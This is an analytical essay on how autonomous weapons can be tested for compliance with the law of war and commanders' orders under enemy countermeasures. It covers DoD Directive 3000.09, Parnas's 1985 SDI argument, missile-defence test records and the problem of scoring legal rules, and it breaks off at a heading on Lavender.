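# Testing Whether Autonomous Military Systems Comply with Law and Orders under Enemy Action

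## What a compliance test has to show

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) uses nearly the same definition. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who picks the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. A ship's defensive gun that detects an incoming missile and fires without waiting for a sailor counts as autonomous, even if the sailor can override it. A missile that homes in on a specific tank chosen by its operator does not, and the department classes it as semi-autonomous. Governments and specialists still disagree about which weapons should count as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap.

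For most weapons, tests establish whether the weapon goes where a soldier aims it, and the soldier is responsible for the aim. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the aiming, so a compliance test has to show, before anyone uses the weapon, that its choice of targets will stay within the law of war and the commander's orders, even when an enemy is trying to make it go wrong. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, describes a similar shift in responsibility for safety, from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

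### An example: the launcher hunt

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives onto it. A commander might send one to find and destroy mobile missile launchers within a marked area for two hours. The launchers are lorries that stop, fire and drive off to hide, so there is little time to send back a picture and wait for an answer, and nobody confirms the individual targets.

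Under the directive, this munition is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous because its operator selects only a type of target, "mobile missile launchers". The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but the department reserves that phrase for a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. The munition would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from this review, chiefly defensive ones under an operator's supervision, but not a munition that goes out to search for targets.

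### Effectiveness, safety and compliance

Effectiveness is how many of the launchers in the area the munition finds and destroys. Safety for its own side depends on avoiding accidents, such as a warhead that goes off on the launch rail or an aircraft that falls on friendly troops. Compliance means staying within the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders, and it covers everything the munition attacks, including targets that are not launchers.

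Good results on one of these questions can hide bad results on another. A munition that destroys nine launchers in ten is very effective, but it might also dive on a fuel tanker once in every ten flights because the tanker looks like a launcher from above. Its score against launchers would not show this. A munition that never attacked anything would never attack unlawfully, but it would be useless. The Department of Defense rules this out in its definition of failure, where the aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable and leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering.

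"Unintended engagement" is the directive's nearest term for a breach of compliance. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It does not cover the case where a commander deliberately sends the munition against ambulances and it attacks them, and a test that measured only obedience would miss that case too. The department deals with it separately, through legal reviews of weapons and by requiring everyone who authorises or operates them to follow the law of war.

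### The rules

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of war, govern most choices of target. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality requires an attacker to hold back if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. None of these rules sets a numerical threshold, and turning them into a pass mark is a separate problem.

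For the munition, distinction looks mostly like a recognition problem, since a missile launcher is a military object almost by definition. Proportionality is harder because it depends on facts the image doesn't show. Destroying a launcher about to fire on a city brings a far greater military advantage than destroying an empty one in a repair yard, and the two may look identical from the air. Precautions depend on timing, because a launcher that stood alone in a field when the munition detected it may be passing a school bus when the dive begins.

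Rules of engagement are orders from a state's political and military leaders about when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They are often stricter than the law. For example, a commander might forbid all strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, even though the law would permit some. The rules can also change overnight, so a munition that followed the old rules in testing may break the new ones. Testers therefore have to show that the munition adopts new rules correctly, as well as that it followed the old ones.

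### Specifications, oracles and coverage

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. (Between states, it means checking that a party keeps an agreement.) Validation means checking that a system which meets its specification does what its users need in practice. Suppose the specification defines a launcher as an eight-wheeled lorry with a long cylinder on its back. The munition might apply that description without error, pass verification, and then attack a lorry carrying a water pipe because the specification is faulty. Judging by the Department of Defense guidebook, such faults are common. It lists requirements for autonomous behaviour that are too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

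A tester also needs a test oracle, a means of deciding whether the system's behaviour in a test was right or wrong. A map and a position log can be enough to check whether the system stayed inside the search area. Judging whether an attack was proportionate may require a panel of military lawyers, who may disagree.

Coverage is how much of the range of possible situations a set of tests has sampled. Each new factor multiplies the number of situations. Ten kinds of vehicle, eight kinds of terrain, six states of weather and light, five degrees of camouflage and four kinds of jamming make 9,600 combinations, not counting variations in where civilians are present. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes read the code and argue that one trial represents many similar ones. That argument is much weaker for components whose workings nobody can inspect, and according to the guidebook,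 their performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

### The stages of testing

Component tests come first, usually at the contractor. Engineers run the recognition software on stored pictures of lorries and launchers, test the fuze on a bench, and feed false signals to the navigation receiver. In developmental testing, engineers fly the whole munition and check it against the specification. In an operational test, ordinary military users operate it under conditions meant to resemble combat, ideally with another unit playing the enemy. Each stage can expose faults that the one before it could not. Software that scored well on stored pictures may do badly once the aircraft banks and the camera shakes. A munition that flew perfectly for its engineers may fail when a tired crew enters the corners of the search area in the wrong order.

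Testing continues after troops receive the weapon for real use. The Department of Defense requires programmes to collect data from the system and to retest any change, so that an update does not degrade a critical safety feature. How much retesting a change needs depends on what the directive calls operating states. For the munition, these would be roughly searching, tracking, attacking and breaking off, and a "state transition matrix" sets out which state can follow which. Suppose a software update lets the munition go straight from searching to attacking, skipping the tracking step in which it checks for people nearby. This changes the matrix, and the department's director of operational testing may then require a new operational test of the whole system.

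This is hard to reconcile with another requirement in the same document. Tests must confirm that programmers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy software using new data, and before fielding, reviewers must see evidence that bad behaviour can be corrected promptly. That is sensible against an enemy who keeps inventing new decoys, but each correction produces a slightly different weapon, to which the earlier test results only partly apply.

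Some evidence suggests that this last stage gets less attention than the policy calls for. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in using it in an operational environment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The auditors also measured the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which has less force than a directive.

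### The text of Directive 3000.09 and its status

The directive, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, is the US military's standing policy on autonomy in weapons. Its testing requirements apply however the Department of Defense buys a weapon. Verification, validation and realistic trials must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary is an opponent who observes a system and changes their behaviour to make it fail. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

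The definition of failure covers coding errors and malfunctions, but also jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and spoofing (sending false signals). If an enemy decoy fools the munition, the department counts that as a failure of the system.

In the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, the purpose of the tests was to "ensure" that the weapon functioned as anticipated. The 2023 version changes this to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a softer requirement. He is right about that paragraph, although "ensure" remains in the directive's separate section on testing. The softer phrase is arguably more accurate, since no finite set of trials can ensure how a weapon will perform in battle, but the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. The 2023 version also adds words about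 realistic and practicable countermeasures after "adaptive adversaries", where the 2012 sentence ended. A tester could read the addition as a reminder to include such countermeasures, or as permission to leave out far-fetched ones.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the section on testing, so testing would still be required, but the senior reviewers would no longer check the results before fielding.

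The 2023 text may not last. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst raised the department's request to increase funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, and asked whether the governance framework was keeping pace. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war in Iran. On 5 June President Trump ordered the update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set a 90-day deadline that ran out around 3 September and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

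As of October 2026, no new version appears to be public. The department may have missed the deadline or finished one without releasing it. Until a new version is released, the 2023 wording is the best available guide to what US testers have to show.

It is also unclear whether a revision would tighten or loosen the testing rules. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for standardised test methods within 120 days, but also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order to ask what would offset the risks if a revision compressed testing, verification and validation. Congress may also legislate. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft with uncertain prospects and a less detailed House bill that leaves more to the Pentagon.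 Meanwhile, the military is planning for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that targeting doctrine revised in April envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

### What the tester of the munition would have to show

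For the launcher hunt, the rules and the directive together impose roughly the following requirements. Each must hold while the enemy interferes.

1. The munition attacks launchers and leaves other things alone, including cranes, tankers, buses and launchers that are already wrecked. Some of the trials should have no launcher in the area at all, since two hours of searching with nothing to find is when a false alarm does the most harm.
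2. It never attacks outside the area or after the two hours. This has to stay true when jamming or false satellite signals have corrupted its own estimate of where it is.
3. It holds back when the likely civilian harm is excessive. If the commander made that judgement in advance, for launchers in open country, the munition must recognise when it is no longer over open country.
4. It breaks off a dive if the situation changes, for instance if people run into the road or the crew surrenders, and it then ends up somewhere harmless.
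5. It obeys a recall or a new restriction, rejects a forged one, and behaves acceptably when the radio link is dead and no order can arrive.
6. Its operators understand what it can and cannot recognise, so that they do not send it over a town full of lorries.
7. The software in the munition that flies is the software that went through the tests, or somebody has retested the difference.
8. It copes with deception in both directions. An enemy may disguise launchers as civilian lorries to save them. An enemy may also dress civilian lorries as launchers, in the hope that the munition will kill the drivers on camera.

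A test team could stage much of this on a desert range with some lorries, dummies and a jammer. But the team would have to guess what the enemy will do for the eighth item and for the interference in all the others.

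## The 1985 argument that a battle system cannot be tested before the battle

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied a shield of satellites, radars and interceptors that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The shield's computers would have to detect the launches, work out where the missiles were heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check for hits, all in about half an hour. A commander might authorise the defence to begin, but nobody would have time to confirm each shot. By today's definition, the shield would have been a very large autonomous weapon system.

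David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the shield's software, because nobody could test it properly before the war it was meant for. He was concerned with effectiveness, but the argument also applies to compliance, because a tester who cannot reproduce the battle cannot see which wrong targets the system would attack in it.

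Two replies followed within months. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, drafted the first, *Computing for SDI* (1985), in July. He wrote that no law of computer science prevents engineers from making very complex programs reliable. The second was *Summer Study 1985* (1985) by the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left. The group accepted much of his diagnosis but proposed a different design.

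### The premises and the replies

Parnas based his case on six features of the planned system. The first is that a program that aims weapons has to contain assumptions about its targets, such as what they look like and how often the sensors need to take a reading. The Soviet Union would not reveal the characteristics of its warheads and decoys, and it could change some of them on the day of the attack. McCarthy agreed that these were uncertain and said the programs would have to adapt. He added that the attacker's devices for getting past the defence would also depend on software that was hard to debug. That may improve the defender's odds, but a tester still wouldn't know which decoys to include. It helps a little that light decoys and heavy warheads separate once they enter the atmosphere, but as little as 40 seconds may remain by then, according to the Eastport Study Group, so the premise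 still stands.

Parnas also argued that enemy action would destroy or jam parts of the network, and that nobody could predict which. Engineers can write software that keeps working when components fail, but he had seen it succeed only when past experience made the failures predictable, the failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions held for the shield. The Eastport Study Group's answer was to let small groups of satellites fight on their own. If a nearby nuclear explosion wiped one satellite's data, the others would carry on while it rebuilt the data from new sensor readings. This weakens Parnas's point about unpredictability, since the design no longer depends on knowing which parts will survive. But the failures still aren't independent, because an enemy can attack many satellites in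 the same way at once.

The computations also had strict deadlines. Engineers normally meet them by working out the heaviest possible load in advance and building a schedule for it. Here the load would depend on how many missiles and decoys the enemy launched, and the computing power left would depend on what the enemy had destroyed. The Eastport Study Group proposed using plenty of fast hardware with simple algorithms and keeping urgent work local. Satellites in one group might exchange data every 10 milliseconds or so, while the picture of the whole battle could be delayed by a second. Computers have become far faster since 1985, so this premise has weakened more than the others, but engineers still cannot work out the heaviest possible load for a raid of unknown size.

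The number of parts was another difficulty, because each sensor and weapon would have its own large program, which its makers would keep changing after deployment. Adams (1990), in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, cites estimates that removing one error has a 5 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another. He also describes a US military communications network that handled messages well in routine use but slowed badly when an exercise connected more regional centres. The Eastport Study Group proposed fixing the rules for exchanging information first and building everything else around them, so that a new sensor would change only one part of the system. Commercial computing has had great success with this approach, but the group admitted that the design of such open systems was still a research topic. Standard connections limit how far a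 fault spreads, but they don't show that the whole system behaves well.

Parnas also argued that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and computer trucks used in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Neither reply disputed this, and it still holds for an all-out nuclear attack, though not for longer wars. Collins (2026), the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told a House subcommittee that his agency supplied software updates to ships and to THAAD, a defence against shorter-range missiles, during combat operations in the Middle East.

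### Testing the parts instead of the whole

The most important premise was that the shield could not be tested realistically, because nobody could stage a Soviet missile attack. Parnas pointed out that even a minor change to a military aircraft's software goes through ground tests and then flight tests that come close to battle conditions, and bugs still turn up in battle.

McCarthy replied that testers could build simulated environments more demanding than the real one, and that mathematicians could prove parts of the program correct. He also had an example. AT&T's telephone switching program was about as long as the 10 million instructions then forecast for the shield, and it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had ever tested it end to end. (A second draft, McCarthy (1985), in *Statement on SDI*, puts the program at close to 50 million lines.)

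The example is good evidence that size alone doesn't make software unreliable. But AT&T knew what telephone traffic looked like, its customers weren't trying to bring the network down, and its engineers could fix faults after the launch. McCarthy was also partly objecting to a different claim, the belief in "inherent limitations in software reliability" that a report in *Science* attributed to Parnas. Parnas did doubt that anyone could build the system, but his conclusion about testing was that people could never be confident they had succeeded, even if the program was correct.

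Supporters of SDI relied heavily on simulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* argued that a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one, so simulations would test the software under realistic conditions. It is true that the computer cannot tell the difference, but a simulation is only as realistic as the people who write it can make it. If they don't know what Soviet decoys look like, they have to guess, and software that passes against the guessed decoys may fail against the real ones. Simulations were often poor even without secret decoys. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, a report from Congress's auditors in the early 1990s, found military programmes that had tested software against inaccurate models and had not tested the integrated system.

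The Eastport Study Group conceded that there could never be a full-scale test short of war. It also judged that the contractors' designs it had seen could not be adequately tested, because the contractors relied on tight central coordination and treated the software as an afterthought that made up less than 5 per cent of the cost. To that extent the group agreed with Parnas, but it thought the problem could be solved by building the shield from units that could each fight alone, testing the units, and inferring how the whole would perform.

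The group compared this with America's own nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested in a full-scale war either. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly 80 per cent of a large salvo to hit, because one missile's malfunction doesn't usually cause another's. Making satellites similarly independent seemed to require few extra shots. In a preliminary simulation, satellites that chose their own targets during the first minutes of missile flight needed only about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones.

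This reply depends on the units failing independently. Suppose each interceptor hits a warhead 80 per cent of the time, and the defence fires four at it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. If the misses happen because one warhead in five comes with a decoy that fools the software, all four interceptors chase the decoy, which is a common-mode failure, and the chance that all four miss is still 1 in 5. Tests of single interceptors would show the same 80 per cent hit rate in both cases.

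The Eastport Study Group saw part of this problem and recommended buying units from different suppliers to make shared weaknesses less likely. It also kept some coordination it thought too valuable to drop, such as deciding in mid-flight which warheads to attack so that no single area was overwhelmed. It admitted that this coordination was difficult to test directly and that testing would have to rely on simulation. So testers can examine the parts realistically, but Parnas's premise still holds for whatever the parts do together and for any weakness they share.

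The two sides also wanted different things from the shield. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally and asked for extremely high confidence that the shield would work. McCarthy wrote that a defence needn't be perfect to deter, and the Eastport Study Group expected early versions mainly to make Soviet planners less certain of success. Uncertainty can help a deterrent, because an attacker cannot count on the defence failing. But it doesn't help with compliance, because a commander who is unsure whether a weapon will attack civilians gains nothing from the enemy being unsure too.

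### Small changes in input, large changes in output

Parnas had a more general reason for distrusting partial tests of software. A bridge is what engineers call a continuous system. Within its normal range, a slightly heavier load bends it slightly more, so an engineer who has measured it under 10 and 20 tonnes can be fairly sure how it will behave under 15. Software moves between a huge number of separate states, and a tiny difference in the input can send it down another path through the program, so an engineer can't be as sure how it will behave between two tested inputs. Computer chips have many states too, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively, while programs rarely have this kind of repetition.

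A tracking program with memory for 1,000 objects might work perfectly with 500 or 1,000 but crash at 1,001. Testers could run any number of trials with 1,000 objects or fewer without discovering this. A successful software test is therefore evidence about other cases only if there is some reason to think the program treats them like the case tested.

Spencer (1991) attacked the demand for realistic testing itself in a later reply, *Predicting system reliability*, posted to an internet forum on computer risks. He observed that nobody tests an airliner in the worst conceivable turbulence or a building in a once-a-century wind. Limits on the space shuttle's payload depended on an emergency landing procedure that nobody had ever tried. Engineers test under milder conditions and extrapolate, and Spencer suspected that people who insisted on testing the worst case often just wanted the project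 cancelled. He thought it more useful to ask which tests allow confident extrapolation.

Spencer was right that a strict demand for worst-case tests would rule out almost every large system. But extrapolation works for a wing because the load on it grows smoothly and physicists understand how. His own example from software is evidence against extrapolating there. At one computer manufacturer, a sudden surge of simulation jobs each evening exposed an operating system fault that could strike only within a window of about a hundred nanoseconds. Ordinary loads had not revealed the fault, even though the code was already in wide use. An enemy, unlike turbulence, can also study a system and choose the conditions it handles worst.

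The launcher-hunting munition is an easier case than Reagan's missile shield. Testers can fly it hundreds of times, it works alone, and a long campaign leaves time to correct the software between flights. But testers still don't know what decoys the enemy will use, and the software is still discontinuous, so a small change in the picture may be enough to change its classification of a vehicle from "lorry" to "launcher".

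### The record of the midcourse interceptors

The United States never built Reagan's shield, but it did build a much smaller one, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, whose interceptors collide with warheads in space. Flight tests began in 1997, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

The Missile Defense Agency lists 92 hits in 112 attempts from 2001 to 2021, or 82 per cent, but this covers four programmes, including three that defend mainly against shorter-range missiles. Counts for the midcourse system alone usually give a success rate of a little over half.

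The system first intercepted a target in the class of an intercontinental missile in May 2017, twenty years after flight testing began. In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one such target for the first time. The target flew from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the second interceptor left California about 50 seconds after the first, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. In December 2023 an upgraded interceptor hit an intermediate-range target that a C-17 transport aircraft released over the ocean, according to Janes.

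In each case the side running the test also supplied the attacker. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* quotes the agency's director at the time as saying that the 2017 target carried decoys and replicated a real threat. The target may have been a good copy of what American intelligence knew about, but it could not include a decoy that intelligence had missed, which is the case that worried Parnas.

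The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, is cautious about what the tests have established. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its assessment for the 2025 financial year, DOT&E credits the midcourse system with the ability to stop "a small number" of missiles that use "simple countermeasures". It has warned since 2021 that adversaries develop threats faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops test targets and models of those threats. It recommends looking into targets whose features testers can vary methodically, to explore many possible threats instead of copying one. It reports significant gaps in the independent checking of the simulations, and rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because there weren't enough resources for future flight tests.

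The United States has also fielded missile defense equipment before fully testing it. A large radar in Alaska, meant to help tell warheads from decoys, entered service in late 2021, although nobody had verified that it could trigger the interceptors. It first tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile in a live test in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long range radar tracks ICBM test target* (2025). The midcourse system only simulated the intercept in that test. Novelly (2026) reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that the interceptor's successor had still not reached its design review in August 2026, after an 18-month delay over motor problems.

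The tests have stayed far below the scale of attack Parnas was writing about. Their successes don't refute him, because he never claimed that a computer couldn't guide one interceptor to one warhead, and their misses don't prove him right, because a test can fail for reasons unrelated to software.

The shorter-range defences have come closer to the test Parnas wanted, because they have been used in combat. Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October 2024, and there was more fighting in 2025 and 2026. Collins told Congress that the American network was performing "exactly as intended", though he runs the agency that developed much of it. DOT&E gave a more useful account, finding the agency's analysis of real engagements "highly valuable" for improving software and for identifying features to add to the test programme. Combat exposed gaps in the tests, as Parnas would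 have expected, but there was time to act on them, which there would not have been in the half-hour war he described.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, which may include thousands of satellites carrying sensors and interceptors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says it will make Reagan's vision a reality. On 24 June 2026 he announced that in its first milestone test the system had "flawlessly and autonomously" found and destroyed every threat. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) reports that the threats were drones and cruise missiles. Destroying those is little evidence that the system could stop ballistic warheads travelling through space among decoys.

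The Golden Dome programme has at least put software first, as the Eastport Study Group advised. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the programme's vice director, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said that its first two large tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and that the office wanted to "learn where failure is". The Pentagon hasn't published the design, but Gibson described it as "absolutely based on disaggregation", which sounds like the Eastport Study Group's proposal.

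Golden Dome may resemble the Eastport Study Group's proposal only superficially. The group wanted separate units that could fight without each other, so that testers could learn something about all of them by testing one. Golden Dome's units may depend heavily on being connected. Collins praises the existing command network because it lets weapons engage threats that their own radars cannot detect. That improves performance, but a weapon that relies on another unit's radar is no longer independent, and a test of the weapon alone leaves out the link that an enemy would try to jam or deceive. Whether Golden Dome can be tested in parts depends on how well each part works after losing its connections, and the published accounts of the tests don't cover that.

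The Missile Defense Agency plans tests at least every quarter, which should catch many faults that occasional tests would miss if Congress funds the testing. That funding was uncertain in August 2026. Collins also said that planners must now assume every enemy missile can manoeuvre throughout its flight, so there is a wider range of attacks to test against than Parnas described. Prototype orbital interceptors should begin flight tests in 2027, and a final test in 2029 is meant to show that they can detect and destroy a missile in flight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. The Pentagon could start buying interceptors in 2030, when the evidence of how they perform against a mass attack would still come from simulation.

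## Turning legal rules into a pass mark

Even if the launcher-hunting munition flies a hundred perfectly realistic missions on a range, somebody still has to review the recordings and mark each decision to attack or hold back as right or wrong. That requires a test oracle, a way to determine the correct decision in each case, and each of the main rules of the law of war makes one hard to find for a different reason.

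### Distinction

Distinction is the easiest rule to score. Testers can photograph thousands of lorries and launchers, label the pictures, and count how often the software's classifications match the labels. This works when a vehicle's appearance settles its legal status, as it usually does for a missile launcher.

The legal status of a person or object can change while its appearance stays the same. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out most of these rules, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian lorry becomes a lawful target when soldiers use it to carry missiles. People's status changes even faster, so the label "enemy soldier" can be out of date within seconds. Soldiers gain protection from attack when they surrender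 or are too badly wounded to fight, and civilians lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities. Testers can stage such changes with actors and record when each one happens, but lawyers would first have to define what counts as surrendering to an uncrewed aircraft.

The treaty also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each classification, so an engineer could define doubt as any score below, say, 0.9. The treaty gives no figure, and a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the software is right nine times out of ten. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) describes a workshop in Stockholm where most of the 27 legal experts, perhaps all, thought that any code for doubt should add a safeguard and not replace human judgement.

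Bruun and colleagues record a legal dispute that affects the launcher hunt. An attack must be aimed at a "specific military objective". Some lawyers think a class of targets is specific enough, while others think an autonomous weapon must be aimed at one particular target. On the stricter reading, the launcher hunt would be unlawful even if the munition made no mistakes, because the commander names only a type of target. Testing can't settle this dispute, so the test team needs an answer from its lawyers before it starts.

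### Proportionality

Testers have no labelled data for scoring proportionality, and the rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. The rule also applies to what the attacker could expect beforehand. An attack may be lawful even if it kills ten people whom nobody could have known about, or unlawful even if it hits a crowded street and happens to kill no one. Testers therefore can't use the result of a strike to decide whether it was lawful, and have to reconstruct what was known when the dive began and judge the attack on that basis.

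Some researchers have tried to calculate the balance anyway. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, imagine an autonomous weapon that meets an armoured column, and they score two groups of situations. The first averages 15 for force protection, their stand-in for military advantage, and 4 for proportionality, where a higher number means that an attack is more likely to be permissible. The second averages 8 and 10. Adding the two numbers together requires weights, and the paper offers three formulas for them:

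| Formula | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the simulated results | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference between attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Departure from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The first two formulas favour using the weapon in the first group of situations, and the third reverses the order. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement matters, since only the third formula includes any. But that formula gives more weight to whichever attribute departs further from the expert's guess about how the simulated results would vary, rather than using the expert's view of how much civilian lives are worth. For proportionality, the expert had guessed a split of 10 to 90 between the two groups, and the simulation gave 20 to 80. That modest difference was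 enough to give proportionality 93 per cent of the weight.

The general approach gives less weight to attributes that vary little between scenarios. In the paper's own example, casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. This may be a reasonable way to choose which scenarios to simulate next, but it would be a terrible legal standard. The paper responds that a decision-maker has already built the importance of each attribute into its scores. That leaves the hard part, judging importance, to whoever sets the scores, and the paper openly assumes that somebody has done it.

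### Precautions

Whether an attacker took every feasible precaution depends on what else the attacker could have done, and a recording shows only what happened. If a bus is passing the launcher and the munition has fuel for another hour, the munition can circle until the bus has gone. But if it has fuel for only one more minute and the launcher's crew is about to fire, waiting may mean losing the target. In a simulator, unlike on a real range, testers can replay the same moment with a later dive, a different approach or no attack at all, and compare the expected harm.

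Calling off an attack is easier to test. A team can drive a remote-controlled bus into the road 20, 10 and 5 seconds before impact to find the latest point at which the munition still breaks off its attack. Somebody still has to decide whether that point is late enough, but a commander who knows the limit can plan around it.

Other precautions come before launch. This treaty rule applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack, so a flight test of the munition alone doesn't cover all of it, such as whether the commander should have picked a smaller warhead or waited until the road was empty at night.

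A correct outcome can mislead too. If the munition flies past a launcher beside a crowd, its software may have detected the crowd and held back, or it may never have detected the launcher. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from a research centre that advises the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a machine's perception, reasoning or choice of action went wrong. Testers need instruments that record the machine's internal processing.

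### One strike in two places

In a hypothetical strike, the munition detects a launcher, checks its shape from two angles, dives, and hits it 40 seconds later. The launcher is on a salt flat that the commander's staff have watched all morning, and nobody is within a kilometre. The strike is lawful. In a second case, the launcher is in a lorry park next to a weekly market and has no missile on it. The same munition performs exactly the same steps, destroys the launcher, and kills thirty shoppers. That strike is very likely unlawful.

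Compliance therefore depends on both the weapon and how it is used, so testers can only pass a weapon for stated conditions. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) reach a similar position from the law in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. They list three things that lawful use presupposes, all of which depend on people as well as on the machine. Users must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably and limit them as the law requires, and investigators must be able to trace the effects back to the people responsible.

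A system's performance also depends on the people who use it. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that a system with 95 per cent reliable software can perform worse in practice than one with 90 per cent, if its users find the remaining errors harder to correct. Many designs rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, but testers don't generally check whether people catch them, or how often people overrule a machine that was right. Although a simulator can run thousands of flights, most test teams can find only a few dozen operators to take part.

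### Rare targets

The setting also determines how often a classifier with a given accuracy is wrong when it flags a target. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass under the munition and 20 of them are launchers. The classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of launchers and 95 per cent of other vehicles. It flags 19 of the 20 launchers, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 vehicles, which is 49. Of the 68 vehicles it flags, 49 (72 per cent) are not launchers.

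Over a military road where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the same classifier would flag 475 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so only 5 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A test range with many launchers and little civilian traffic produces a similar result, which overstates how reliable the flags would be where launchers are rarer.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In the first example, useless software that never flagged anything would be right about 980 vehicles in 1,000, or 98 per cent, and would score higher than the 95 per cent classifier. Akay and colleagues invent rules of engagement for their example that require an overall accuracy of at least 88 per cent, so both the useless software and the dangerous 95 per cent classifier would pass.

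To cut the share of flags that are wrong to about one in ten while still finding 19 launchers, the software could flag only two of the other 980 vehicles, which means classifying 99.8 per cent of them correctly. A second look from another angle might achieve nearly as much. If the errors on the two looks were independent, requiring both to be positive would leave about 18 launchers and two or three other vehicles flagged. But a water tanker that looks like a launcher from the south may well look like one from the east, in which case the second look adds little.

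### The sample check of Lavender

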